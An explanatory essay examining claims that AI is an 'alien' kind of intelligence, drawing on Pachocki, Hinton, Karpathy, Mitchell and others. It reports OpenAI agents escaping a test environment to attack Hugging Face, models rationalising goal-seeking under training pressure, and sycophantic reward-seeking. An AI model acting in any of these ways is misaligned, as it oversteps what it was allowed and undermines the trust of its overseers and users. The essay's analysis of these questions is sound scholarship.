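# Humans and AI as Two Kinds of Intelligence, and What Their Differences Mean for Coexistence

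## What is claimed when AI is called a different kind of intelligence?

Intelligence here means the ability to learn, reason and solve problems in many kinds of situations. For most of history only animals had it, and humans had the most. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, find mathematical proofs and operate computers. Some researchers who build and study these systems think they have a different kind of intelligence from ours. Several call it alien, and some warn that because such a mind did not come about as ours did, we should not expect it to treat us as we treat each other.

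In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gave that warning in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He wrote that AI would increasingly drive its own development over the next few years, and that he feared nobody was prepared for the consequences. He could point to recent events. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI had just begun to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model that the company itself rated "critical" for cybersecurity risk. Some weeks earlier, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act through software tools over many steps) had broken out of a test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

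In the essay's central inference, Pachocki argues that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence, so "we cannot assume it adheres to human principles by default", or that it generalizes from them as a person would. To generalize is to apply what one has learned to new situations. A child who learns not to grab a sister's toys will usually work out, without another lesson, that the neighbour's bicycle is off limits too, but an AI system given the same lesson might never make that connection.

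This claim is milder than the essay's title suggests. "Cannot assume" is not a prediction of hostility, and someone could accept the inference and still expect a particular system to behave well, given enough evidence about it. Pachocki says that evidence is poor. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalization, so they have to test, and he says OpenAI's main way of checking, reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, is becoming less reliable as models improve.

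### The argument in three steps

By "process" Pachocki means the way a mind comes into being: evolution, upbringing and culture for a human, training data and rewards for an AI system. "Origin" is a clearer word for that, and it leaves "process" for the steps inside a system that turn input into behavior. The larger worry behind talk of alien minds can then be stated as three linked claims, called here the two-kinds argument: AI works by a different process from the human mind, that process shapes how AI treats people, and how AI treats people determines how the two will coexist.

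Pachocki does not put it this way, and his sentence alone would not establish the argument's final conclusion. Each step in the argument could also be wrong.

The first claim fails if AI systems reach their answers through much the same inner steps as people do. They might, because language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from an enormous record of human writing, and imitating the products of human thought closely enough may require learning some of its methods. To settle the question, researchers would need evidence from the systems' inner workings or from the pattern of their mistakes.

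The second fails if process makes little difference to conduct. It would count against it if different kinds of systems treated people in similar ways after similar training, or if similar systems treated people very differently. Humans already provide many examples of the latter, since nurses and torturers have the same sort of brain. OpenAI's models may provide another. Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, where alignment is the effort to get an AI system to pursue the goals and hold the values its makers intend. Both are language models, so if he is right, conduct changed while the kind of system did not. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, doubted the comparison. He thought Astra might be better aligned in some ways and not in others, and wanted a more precise measure, such as the percentage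 drop in misbehaviour on typical tasks. Even a clear result would show only that training matters, and process could matter too.

The third link fails if something other than how AI treats people determines the outcome. Even a perfectly considerate system could do the work of thousands of experts for the few people who own the computer it runs on, and Pachocki himself counts that concentration of power among the dangers. Such a system would also exist alongside agents trained to commit crimes.

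### How companies make a language model

Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed". What grows is a neural network, a large set of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on such networks, explained the basic idea in a radio interview, WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025). The network starts with random connection strengths and learns by changing them. The hard part is deciding whether to strengthen or weaken each connection. Hinton recalled that most computer scientists once thought this could not produce anything complicated unless a lot of structure was built in beforehand.

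In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that might come next. Its penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that did come next. If *p* was one half, the penalty is about 0.69; if *p* was one in a hundred, it is about 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts each connection slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and moves on to more text. Nobody programs in rules of grammar or morals. Pachocki writes that an immense number of these steps produces a system that works through abstract concepts and can simulate facets of human behaviour. Researchers can identify small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but they cannot describe the whole system in a way they fully understand.

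The second stage is reinforcement learning, or training with rewards. The model attempts tasks, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to a good score. Developers reward success at hard problems, which is how recent models learned to reason at length before they answer. They also reward good behaviour. A grader, usually another AI, compares the model's actions with a written statement of principles called a "spec" or "constitution".

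Companies then use the model, increasingly as an agent. An agent receives a goal, takes an action such as running a program, reads the result and chooses the next action. Kahn reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every human working day.

A model working as an agent soon encounters situations that its training did not cover. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. Goal alignment is whether the AI tries to do what someone has asked of it, while value alignment is whether it can hold to broad principles and act reasonably when its instructions are unclear or in conflict, or when someone is working against it. He cares most about value alignment, and he uses the Hugging Face attack as an example of how it fails. The agents kept to one boundary by not tricking people into helping them, but they took other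 actions that were outside their task and went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

That is fair evidence that a principle did not generalize as its makers had hoped, but weaker evidence that AI generalizes differently from people. People, too, will keep the one rule drilled into them and break related ones, and Pachocki offers no comparison with human hackers given the same job.

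His other example has the same difficulty. Developers can also try to give the model a good character by drawing on the decent parts of the human writing in its pretraining data. But Pachocki says that enough further training on very hard objectives can teach the model to adjust its good-seeming thoughts until they permit whatever achieves the goal. This is motivated reasoning, which is common in humans, and Mowshowitz remarks that all known minds are vulnerable to it.

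The two men also disagree about what character training does. Pachocki thinks of it as selecting a persona already present in the data, while Mowshowitz thinks of it as sculpting something new. If training mostly selects, an AI system's character has a partly human origin, which weakens the premise that it comes from somewhere fundamentally different. The premise stands if training sculpts, though the new character could as easily turn out better than its human models as worse.

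### Marr's three levels

To say whether two systems share a process, one first has to choose a level of description. The usual levels come from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, and *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) presents them as questions. At the computational level, the question is what abstract problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would look like. At the algorithmic level, it is which steps and representations the system uses to approximate that solution, and at the implementation level, it is how physical parts carry them out.

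Two pocket calculators can both get 42 for 27 plus 15 by different methods. One adds the units, puts down 2, carries 1 and adds the tens. The other starts at 27 and counts up fifteen times, so it takes longer as the second number grows. Their errors also differ. If the first calculator omits the carry, it shows 32, while if the second miscounts, it is more likely to show 41 or 43. Someone who saw only correct answers and did not time them could not tell that the methods differed.

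In the two-kinds argument, "process" refers to the middle of Marr's three levels of analysis, which describes the method a system uses to solve a problem. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies Marr's scheme to AI and recommends starting at the top level, the problem being solved, because the training objective is the part researchers understand well. Pretraining shapes a language model to predict text, whereas cognitive scientists explain much of human behaviour as a good solution to the pressures of an environment. This difference in problems leaves open whether the methods differ too. Counting sheep and counting votes are different problems solved by the same method, and calculators can use different methods to add.

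Similar behaviour does not settle whether AI is a different kind of intelligence. Many psychologists took certain human abilities as evidence that the mind works by applying rules to symbols. Modern neural networks now behave in similar ways, and *Whither symbols* argues that this undermines much of that evidence. The behaviour revealed less about how people think than many psychologists supposed, so the similarity does not show that the networks think as people do.

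### Different material, different process, different origin

Calling AI "a different kind of intelligence" can mean that it is made of different material, works by a different process, or has a different origin. People often mean all three, but one can differ without the others.

The same process can run on different materials. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess consciousness in AI, illustrates Marr's bottom level with Python code on a MacBook, C++ on a PC and a person sorting index cards by hand. All three can follow the same sorting procedure. Systems made of the same material can also use different processes, as the two calculators would if they contained identical chips. Finally, two machines can do the same thing in the same way and differ only in origin. For example, an engineer might program the carrying rule into one calculator, while another starts from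 random settings and arrives at the same rule after a million rewarded guesses.

This last case is awkward for Pachocki because his premise is about AI's origin, while his conclusion is about its conduct. To connect them, he needs some reason to think that a mind's origin affects how it turns out, and in the calculators it had no effect. But addition is a special case, because each problem has one right answer and rewarding that answer pushes every learner towards it. Nobody can write down the right way to treat people in every situation that may come up, so training leaves far more room for minds with different histories to turn out differently. That is probably the best reason to take his inference seriously. He claims only that there is reason to doubt how AI will behave, and this supports that claim.

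A claim that AI differs in material may also include other differences. *From cacophony to hierarchy* argues that Marr's bottom level lumps together the causal structure of the parts, the functions of a living organism and the organism's ties to its surroundings. A brain is made of cells, and it is also part of a body that has to eat. Someone who says that AI is different because it runs on silicon may be thinking of its lack of such a body.

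### Who speaks of alien minds, and why

Pachocki uses the phrase to argue for restraint. He wants voluntary slowdowns until there are shared safety standards, and he wants governments to coordinate on future development.

Hinton uses the comparison to aliens to frighten people, more or less openly. In *Living with Alien Beings*, his abstract for a talk at MIT, he says he will speculate on why the public is not more scared that AI will take over. In August 2025 he said that people would be terrified if a telescope showed an alien invasion about ten years away, and that we are making the aliens ourselves, as Mint's *Godfather of AI warns AI systems are turning into ‘alien beings’* reported. MIT IMES's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2026) describes a lecture in which he returned to the theme and discussed how people might live alongside superintelligent AI. By October 2026 he was saying that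 society had only a couple of years to adapt to beings of a different type, according to Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026).

In *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI: "They're Beings Like Us"*, a June 2026 interview with Big Technology, Hinton says that AI models are already conscious and that intelligence is not only biological. The aliens he describes differ from people in material and in how digital minds can learn and share what they know, but he doubts that humans have anything AI will not eventually get. He worries less about these differences than about AIs becoming smarter than us and companies racing to build them. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covers a talk in which he compared that race to the competition between warring bands that made our ancestors loyal to their own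 group and nasty to others. Hinton therefore expects trouble partly because AI's origin has something in common with ours, while Pachocki expects it because the origins differ.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, rejects the word "beings". In the rebuttal that Lichtenberg quotes, he calls the systems interactive fiction, trained to predict the language of actual beings. He accepts the first step of the two-kinds argument, that the underlying mechanisms are very different from ours, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion from it. His objection is strongest against claims about consciousness. It is less reassuring about conduct, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so whether or not they were conscious.

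Others use the word "alien" to describe the experience of encountering AI. Jack Clark, in his newsletter Import AI (2026), imagines people visiting places online where a hundred thousand aliens are talking in languages the visitors cannot follow and using currencies that suit AI agents better than humans. The strangeness comes from the society the agents form, and would remain even if each agent were friendly.

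Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and cognitive scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, puts the idea to more practical use. Asked about alien intelligence in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she said that AI systems work, learn and reason very differently from humans even though they learned from human language. This is a claim about process, and she wants better experiments to investigate it. In the abstract of *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, a lecture she gave in 2025 at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, she notes that the systems beat humans on many tests of humanlike abilities but struggle in unhumanlike ways with real tasks that need those abilities. She attributes this partly to AI researchers' neglect of well-founded methods for testing cognition, and proposes borrowing such methods from scientists who study animals and babies.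 In her written version of the lecture, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she credits the framing to the developmental psychologist Michael Frank, who calls human children another kind of alien intelligence. Children share our material and our evolutionary history, so calling an intelligence alien in this sense need not imply that it differs from us in those respects or that an international agreement is needed to slow it down.

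## Are there two kinds of intelligence, or many?

If a human infant can count as an alien intelligence, there seem to be more than two kinds. Aaron Sloman, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University of Birmingham, made a similar point in a 1984 paper about what he called the space of possible minds, which Philip Ball (2022) quotes at length in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman described differences between adults and infants, between cultures, between chimpanzees, dogs and mice, and between all of those and machines. Machines also differ from one another, and even identical computers differ if they run different programs.

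A space, in this sense, arranges things by their properties, as a paint chart arranges colours by hue and brightness. Shanahan (2018) explains in *The Space of Possible Minds* that Sloman's space includes the minds that evolved on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and any that people might build. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treats every mind as software and proves that there are infinitely many, but this doesn't show how they group together.

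Sloman wanted to abandon the idea of one major boundary between things with minds and things without. "The space is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy", he wrote, and he expected it to have many divisions and extremes. In later work, he added a second space made up of niches, which are sets of requirements that a design can meet well or badly. Designs can succeed in different ways, so comparing two of them usually reveals trade-offs and seldom gives a yes-or-no answer.

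### A map with a gap in it

For decades hardly anyone tried to map the different kinds of intelligence. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) attempts this with a method biologists already use for organisms. Biologists have never agreed on a definition of life, so some of them instead choose a few dimensions that seem to matter, place known cases along them and look at where the cases cluster. Then they ask why the other regions are empty. Evolution may never have produced anything there, such things may be physically impossible, or engineers may not yet know how to build them.

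Solé and colleagues draw three of these maps. One covers cells, slime moulds and other systems without neurons, and another covers pairings of people with AI. The third, which bears most on the two-kinds argument, covers animals with nervous systems together with artificial systems. Its dimensions are computational complexity, the amount of interaction between agents, and agency. Animals are spread widely across this map. Ants and termites have simple individuals and dense interaction, honeybees have somewhat more individual agency, and humans have the most. Artificial systems cluster at high computational complexity and low agency, with a large gap between them and the more agentic animals.

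The gap comes from how Solé and colleagues define "agency", which is a system's capacity to manage its interactions with its surroundings so that it continues to exist. They also offer a formula for how much a system's own choices affect its survival. A bacterium dies if it stops acting, whereas an engineer can pause, copy or restart a program without any loss to it. The program's objectives also come from outside it.

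This difference is real, but the gap on the map partly reflects how agency is defined. If agency means keeping oneself alive, anything with a backup copy will score low, however much it does. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face would score near the bottom. If agency instead means the ability to pursue a goal through many steps in unfamiliar conditions, they would score much higher and the gap would shrink. The width of the gap also can't be measured, because the researchers positioned the systems relative to one another and describe the spaces as "non-metric".

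Researchers are also building systems that combine living and artificial parts. Engineers have built robots steered by living neurons in a dish. In another experiment, José Halloy and co-workers gave small robots the chemical cues and movements that insects respond to, then put them into groups of insects. The mixed groups reached collective decisions in the same way as groups of insects alone, and the robots could sway the outcome even when outnumbered. Solé and colleagues conclude that the interactions mattered here, not what the members were made of. This is some evidence that different kinds of minds need not behave differently, though the experimenters had designed these robots to fit in.

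### Degree or class?

The maps reflect an old dispute about cognition, the taking in and using of information. Some people think a bacterium swimming towards food and a person planning dinner differ in the degree and organization of their cognition, because single cells already show rudimentary feedback, learning and regulation of behaviour. Others think cognition requires specific features, such as a nervous system, the ability to manipulate symbols, or states like belief and intention. They worry that a looser standard would include anything that responds to its environment.

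The two views are easier to combine than this suggests, because a property can vary by degree while the things that have it still form clusters. Solé and colleagues treat cognition as graded and also find "clustered regions rather than smooth continua".

Neither view of cognition gives the two-kinds argument much support. If cognition is a matter of degree, people draw the line between humans and AI for their own convenience. If it comes in classes, there may be more than two, and the important line may fall somewhere else. Requiring a nervous system would group humans with mice and exclude every computer, while requiring symbol manipulation might group humans with some computers and exclude mice. The philosopher Paul Dumouchel sensibly argues in *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* (2019) that intelligence is too poorly defined for anyone to measure the human and artificial forms on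 a single scale, but that we can still compare them on particular points, such as embodiment, autonomy and judgement.

### Are "human" and "AI" natural kinds?

A division between kinds of intelligence is useful in this argument only if it supports predictions about members of each kind that we have not yet met.

Philosophers call categories that do this natural kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the world and not merely human interests. Iron is a standard example. After testing some pieces of iron with a magnet, you can be confident about the next piece. The class of round green things, an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is not a natural kind. It includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls, and knowing that something belongs to it tells you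 only that the thing is round and green. Jade is more misleading because two distinct minerals share the name, so a finding about one piece may not hold for another.

Some philosophers add stricter conditions, such as that nothing can fall between two kinds. Chlorine atoms have 17 protons and argon atoms have 18, and no atom has a number in between. Others require only a cluster of properties that tend to occur together for some causal reason. On that looser account, a kind need not be natural in the everyday sense, so canoes and money could qualify.

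"Human" fits the looser account well, since a surgeon who has operated on a few hundred people knows roughly what to expect inside the next one. "Human" fits the strict account less well, because species change gradually and there may be no stretch of DNA shared by all members of a species and by nothing else. Many philosophers of biology therefore think of a species as a single large individual, spread out over time, with organisms as its parts. On this view, an animal is a cat because of its descent, so a catlike creature that evolved on another planet would not be a cat.

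A creature's descent determines only what we call it. The alien cat might still stalk birds, so the example does not by itself support Pachocki's warning, which he bases on AI's separate origin.

AI is harder to treat as a single kind of intelligence. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, define it as a broad range of computer tools for complex cognitive tasks, including many that only humans used to do. This definition groups systems by what they do for us, much as "culinary vegetables" groups plants by their use in cooking. It covers language models, image generators, robots, programs that prove theorems, and chess engines, which search through possible moves by exact rules. Discovering that language models make up facts doesn't teach a researcher anything about chess engines, which also can't be persuaded to change a move. Engineers can copy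 and restart all of these systems, as Solé and colleagues stress, but they can do the same with a spreadsheet, so this shared property doesn't make AI a distinct kind.

A category can be too broad to describe a single kind of thing, while narrower categories within it do. Some philosophers think this is true of memory, which may not be one kind of thing even if memory for events and memory for facts each are. Similarly, "language model" is a better candidate for a single kind than "AI". Companies make language models by similar methods from overlapping collections of text, which is a good causal reason for them to share strengths and faults.

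So the argument's first step needs rewording, since it could sensibly be about language models, or agents built on them, but not about AI in general. Even then, a kind that supports some predictions may be no use for others. The philosopher John Dupré holds that the world contains many real groupings that cut across each other. For example, botanists group garlic and onions with lilies and gardeners don't, and Dupré thinks both are right for their own purposes. Similarly, a language model belongs with a chess engine if we sort minds by what they are made of, but it might belong with a well-read person if we sort them by what they learned from. For coexistence, we would want to sort minds by how they treat people, which neither scheme was designed to do.

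### Planets of intelligence

Tanya Klowden, who studies art, and the mathematician Terence Tao want to stop treating human intelligence as the standard case. They compare this change to the one Copernicus began in astronomy. People once thought the Earth was the fixed centre of the universe and different in nature from everything in the sky, then learned that it was one planet among many. Klowden and Tao write that human and artificial intelligences likewise belong to "the same ontological category", meaning that they are the same basic sort of thing, though with many differences. This view still allows us to care most about human intelligence, just as we can care most about our own planet.

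Klowden and Tao argue, in part, that people judge humans and AI by different standards. Humans are also uneven in their abilities and sometimes get the right answer by rote or luck, but when an AI system does so, critics take it as proof that the system understands nothing. Klowden and Tao also warn that anyone who insists on a special human essence may end up defending a shrinking list of things that AI cannot do.

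"Coexist" then means something like what has happened in chess. For decades, no grandmaster has been able to beat the best engines, yet the game thrives. Players train with engines, revisit old theory with them, look for weaknesses in them and invent contests that allow different amounts of machine help. This outcome is attractive, but chess is an easy case. A chess engine does nothing outside chess, and people decide when it may play, so they could simply keep holding human tournaments.

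Klowden and Tao also describe AI in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They define it as a set of tools and want it to stay "human-centered", but their Copernican view likens it to a planet, something humans coexist with rather than use. They expect AI to go from convenient tool to partner to collaborator, so the Copernican view may be largely a forecast of that later relationship.

### A technology and not a mind

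A group of social and computer scientists thinks it is a mistake to compare large models with human minds. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) group the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. They explain that a market price compresses a vast amount of detail about who makes what and who wants it, so buyers can act on the price without knowing the details. A large model compresses recorded culture in a similar way. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on the work of thousands of earlier applicants whose letters were in the training data.

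Farrell and colleagues suggest that people see a mind in chatbots because they find it hard to think about large social systems and easy to think about characters. They describe chatbots as successors to Hercules and Peter Rabbit. Real agents, they argue, perceive a changing world and act on it, revise their ideas as evidence comes in, and come up with new goals. They grant that an artificial system might one day do all this, but in 2025 they thought that making existing models larger would not achieve it. Shalizi (2025), one of the four, wrote separately that language models are more like a new form of information retrieval than like minds. In May 2026 Farrell and Shalizi repeated the case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, calling it a "category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

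If Farrell and colleagues are right, people live with AI as they live with markets, arguing over who gains and loses and building institutions to limit the damage, as earlier generations did with libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks. On this view, "coexist" is the wrong word, or at least it does not describe a relationship between two parties. Farrell and colleagues explicitly reject the idea of a battle between machines and humans, which they think hides the struggles among humans.

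How well does this fit AI agents? The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald raised a difficulty before agents were common, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). They first defend the idea that a model's words have meaning only second-hand, as a photocopy's do, even when the text is entirely new. But models also invent names for new things. If a model finds an unknown fault in a program, names it and keeps using the name, no earlier author has used that word to mean that fault. The simplest explanation, they say, may be that the model has limited beliefs and intentions. Some philosophers hold that a system has such states whenever they explain its behaviour well.

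Training with rewards adds to the difficulty because it takes a model beyond summarizing what people wrote, even if the model started from their writing. *Position* (2025), a paper on agents built from language models, takes a middle view. It accepts that they can act on their own in finance, law and software, but concludes that they are not agents in the normal sense.

I would not take much comfort from the technology view even if it is correct.

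Farrell and colleagues themselves describe how central banks reduced the economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, which allowed the problems that led to the 2008 financial crisis to build up. Millions of people suffered from the crisis even though no one wanted it.

### Corporations got there first

Other writers agree that markets and companies are the right comparison but draw the opposite lesson. The economist Glen Weyl, quoted in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), says superintelligence is already all around us in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because they can do things no person can do alone.

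Years earlier, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) argued in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* that two distinct kinds of intelligent beings already inhabit the planet, people and corporate entities. By a standard textbook definition, an agent is anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. A corporation does both, and it also makes plans and pursues goals. It is also distinct from its leaders, as Apple showed when it fired its founder, Steve Jobs. Farrell and Shalizi would deny that a corporation has intentions, so they and Kuipers disagree more about what an agent is than about what corporations do.

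On this view, people have long coexisted with nonhuman intelligences, and the task is to settle rights and responsibilities. Kuipers did not think this coexistence had gone especially well. Shame and guilt restrain people where the law does not reach, but a corporation feels neither. It can also split, merge or hide behind a dummy company, which makes it hard to hold responsible, and an AI system that anyone can copy poses a similar problem. Corporations also influence the laws meant to restrain them. Kuipers feared that people could be subjugated, as dairy cows are, rather than driven extinct, but he thought better rules could prevent this.

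The comparison has limits. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* points out that a company can do enormous amounts of work in parallel but cannot write an operating system in a minute, and that ten thousand average physicists would probably not have come up with general relativity. AI could exceed people in speed and quality of thought as well as in numbers.

A corporation also depends on people. Kuipers notes that most of its knowledge is in the heads and skills of its human members. Those members can also refuse an order or report a crime. But his definition of a corporate entity requires only that it consist of intelligent agents, which need not be human. As companies hand more of their work to AI agents, fewer people will be able to refuse an order.

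## What differences follow from the way brains and AI systems are made?

When an experienced employee leaves a company, much of what she knows goes with her. She can write notes for her successor or sit beside him for a month, but nobody can copy her knowledge directly from her brain. A language model stores what it learned during training in a file of numbers called weights, which are the strengths of the connections in its network. Anyone with the file can run as many copies of the model as their computers can hold.

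Hinton based a theory of intelligence on this difference. He presented it at Cambridge in May 2023 in a lecture called "Two Paths to Intelligence", and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) includes his summary.

### Mortal and immortal computation

The first path is digital computing, which keeps software separate from hardware. Manufacturers make chips so precisely that a program gives the same result on any of them, and each transistor uses enough power to be clearly on or off. The precision and the power are expensive, but people needed them in order to tell a computer exactly what to do.

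A machine that learns could do without this separation of software from hardware. It could learn to use whatever its own parts do, including their quirks, as a brain does. Hinton calls this mortal computation. In his 2022 definition, which *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes, the learned parameter values are useful only in the hardware that learned them, so the computation "dies with the hardware". An immortal computation can run on another copy of the hardware. Nobody has yet defined mortal computation in positive terms, so for now it means any computation that is not immortal.

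Computation that is tied to one piece of hardware, and so dies with it, can use less energy. To multiply two 16-bit numbers, a digital chip combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, which takes about 16 × 16 = 256 small operations. A neuron multiplies physically, because a voltage applied across a conductance produces a current equal to their product. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of a lecture at Queen's University in Canada, reports this 256-fold saving. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts. It also grows by itself, whereas chips have to be made in a factory.

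Mortal machines have difficulty teaching one another. One machine's connection strengths would be meaningless in another's hardware, so the learner has to imitate the teacher's outputs. Hinton calls this "a slow and painful process".

Digital models can share knowledge faster, either by copying the file or by merging what several copies have learned. Suppose two copies start with a connection at 0.50 and then read different books. The first copy's reading would raise it by 0.04 and the second's by 0.02. Both copies instead add the average, 0.03, and end at 0.53. This works because the connection does the same job in both networks. Two brains have no such matching connections, so they can't average their changes.

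### A trillion weights and a hundred bits

Copying a model with a trillion 16-bit weights moves 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Hinton estimates that a sentence carries roughly 100 bits, so the copy carries as many bits as 160 billion sentences. A person speaking one sentence every five seconds, day and night, would need about 25,000 years to say that many.

Hinton's ratios vary, mostly with the size of the model he has in mind. In Stellar Moments' summary of his Hobart lecture (2026), he compares a billion shared bits with 100, a factor of ten million. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes him saying that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits, which against the same 100 would make the factor ten billion.

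None of these figures measures knowledge. A network with random weights has learned nothing, yet its file is as large as a trained network's. Copies that merge already have nearly everything in common, so most of the numbers repeat what the recipient had. Even a well-trained model retains little of each text it was trained on. A version of the language model Llama 3 with 70 billion weights was trained on 15 trillion tokens (the fragments into which these systems divide text). In the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calculates that it stores 0.07 bits per token. His guest, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, calls the result a "hazy recollection" of the internet.

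The figure of 100 bits probably understates what a sentence can do between people, because speaker and listener share a language and a great deal of background. A driver who hears "the bridge is out" can change her route, warn others and work out that she will be late.

These corrections narrow the gap but don't close it. A new copy of a model that can write software has that skill immediately, and no number of sentences would give it to a new employee as quickly. Digital models also have an advantage in teaching by imitation. A human teacher gives the right answer, while a teacher model can give a student model its probabilities for about 32,000 possible next tokens. Even the tiny probabilities are informative. If the answer is "BMW", the probabilities for "garbage truck" and "carrot" may both be small, but the one for "garbage truck" will be much larger, which teaches the student something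 about cars.

### Do digital minds learn better, or just read more?

Hinton concludes that digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge. In a television interview that Digital Scholarship quotes, he points out that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections, while a brain has about 100 trillion. The chatbots still hold far more knowledge, which suggests to him that they have a better way of getting it into their connections.

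Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher, has criticized Hinton's claims about the advantages of parallel learning and of backpropagation, the procedure digital models use to learn. The evidence for both claims is weaker than the evidence that models can be copied.

The comparison of connections leaves out how much each side has read. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day over 80 years would finish about 7 billion words. Reading Llama 3's training text would take that person well over a thousand lifetimes. A chatbot could therefore know thousands of times more than a person while learning less from each page. Hinton would rightly reply that parallel copies make so much reading possible, but that is an advantage in the amount read.

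Merging also achieves less than his favourite illustration suggests. He imagines a thousand students who take one course each, share their weights as they go and end up knowing all thousand courses. But averaging the weights dilutes what each copy learns. If one copy in a thousand raises a connection's weight by 0.04 and the rest leave it unchanged, the average increase is 0.00004. And when all the copies read random samples of similar text, averaging produces a single step, with its random error reduced by a factor of about 32 (the square root of 1,000), rather than a thousand successive steps. Engineers can compensate in part by taking larger steps, but a thousand copies will not generally learn a thousand times as fast.

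Backpropagation finds the change each connection needs by tracing an error backwards from the output. In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018), Bartunov, Santoro, Hinton and colleagues call backpropagation impossible to implement in a real brain. They tested several learning rules that a brain might plausibly use. Many did well at recognizing handwritten digits, but the main alternatives did significantly worse than backpropagation on harder sets of photographs.

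That is evidence against the rules researchers had invented, but the brain may use none of them. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that researchers were still looking for biologically workable alternatives to backpropagation. In a podcast transcript from The Singju Post, Hinton admits that nobody knows how a brain gets the information it needs to decide whether to strengthen a connection. It is hard to show that backpropagation is better than the brain's method while that method is unknown.

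### Karpathy's ghosts

Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, thinks the pressure that shaped a mind matters more than what the mind is made of. He developed the idea in late 2025 in response to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton wants AI to learn from its own experience, as he thinks animals do, without first imitating large amounts of human text.

Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, doubts that animals learn from scratch by trial and error. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It could not do this so soon if it had to start by twitching its muscles at random and noticing what worked, so evolution must have supplied most of the skill in advance. Engineers cannot rerun evolution, so they give a network a head start by pretraining it on text from the internet. Karpathy calls this pretraining "our crappy evolution".

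Patel had a good objection to this. He put human DNA at three gigabytes, which is 24 billion bits, or about one bit for every 4,000 connections in the brain. So DNA cannot store the strength of each connection. It has to encode a way of growing and learning, whereas pretraining puts knowledge directly into the weights. Karpathy agreed about the compression but answered that pretraining also builds general problem-solving circuits, and that models might do better if developers could keep those circuits and remove some of the knowledge.

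Karpathy thinks the product of this process is more like a ghost than an animal. He describes it as a fully digital, imperfect replica of people, distilled from the documents they wrote. In a later post, *The space of minds*, he lists the pressures that shape animals and AI systems and the traits he thinks those pressures produce.

| Mind | Pressure | What Karpathy thinks it produces |
|---|---|---|
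| Animal | Survival in a dangerous physical world | A continuous, embodied self that tries to preserve itself |
| Animal | Natural selection | Drives for power, status, dominance and reproduction; fear, anger and disgust |
| Animal | Life among others | Skill at reading minds, bonding, forming alliances and telling friend from foe |
| Animal | Balancing exploration against using what it knows | Curiosity, fun and play |
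| Language model | Predicting human text | A "shape shifter" that can imitate any part of its training data |
| Language model | Rewards for completing tasks | An urge to guess what the task is and collect the reward |
| Language model | Trials of which version keeps users coming back | A craving for the average user's approval, which leads to flattery |

Karpathy grants that the materials, the learning algorithms and the way each mind operates also differ. He puts the pressure first because it determines how a mind will change as the process continues. An animal that fails badly at any one of many tasks may die, so evolution favours all-round competence. A language model's abilities are more uneven because failing at an unusual task only loses it some reward, and only if its training included that task.

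Karpathy offers the table's last column as a way of thinking and has not tested it. "Craving" is a loose word for a tendency. He told Patel that people hardly use reinforcement learning for intellectual work, a contrast with AI that Mowshowitz disputes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. Mowshowitz thinks people do use it, because assuming so helps him predict other people and himself.

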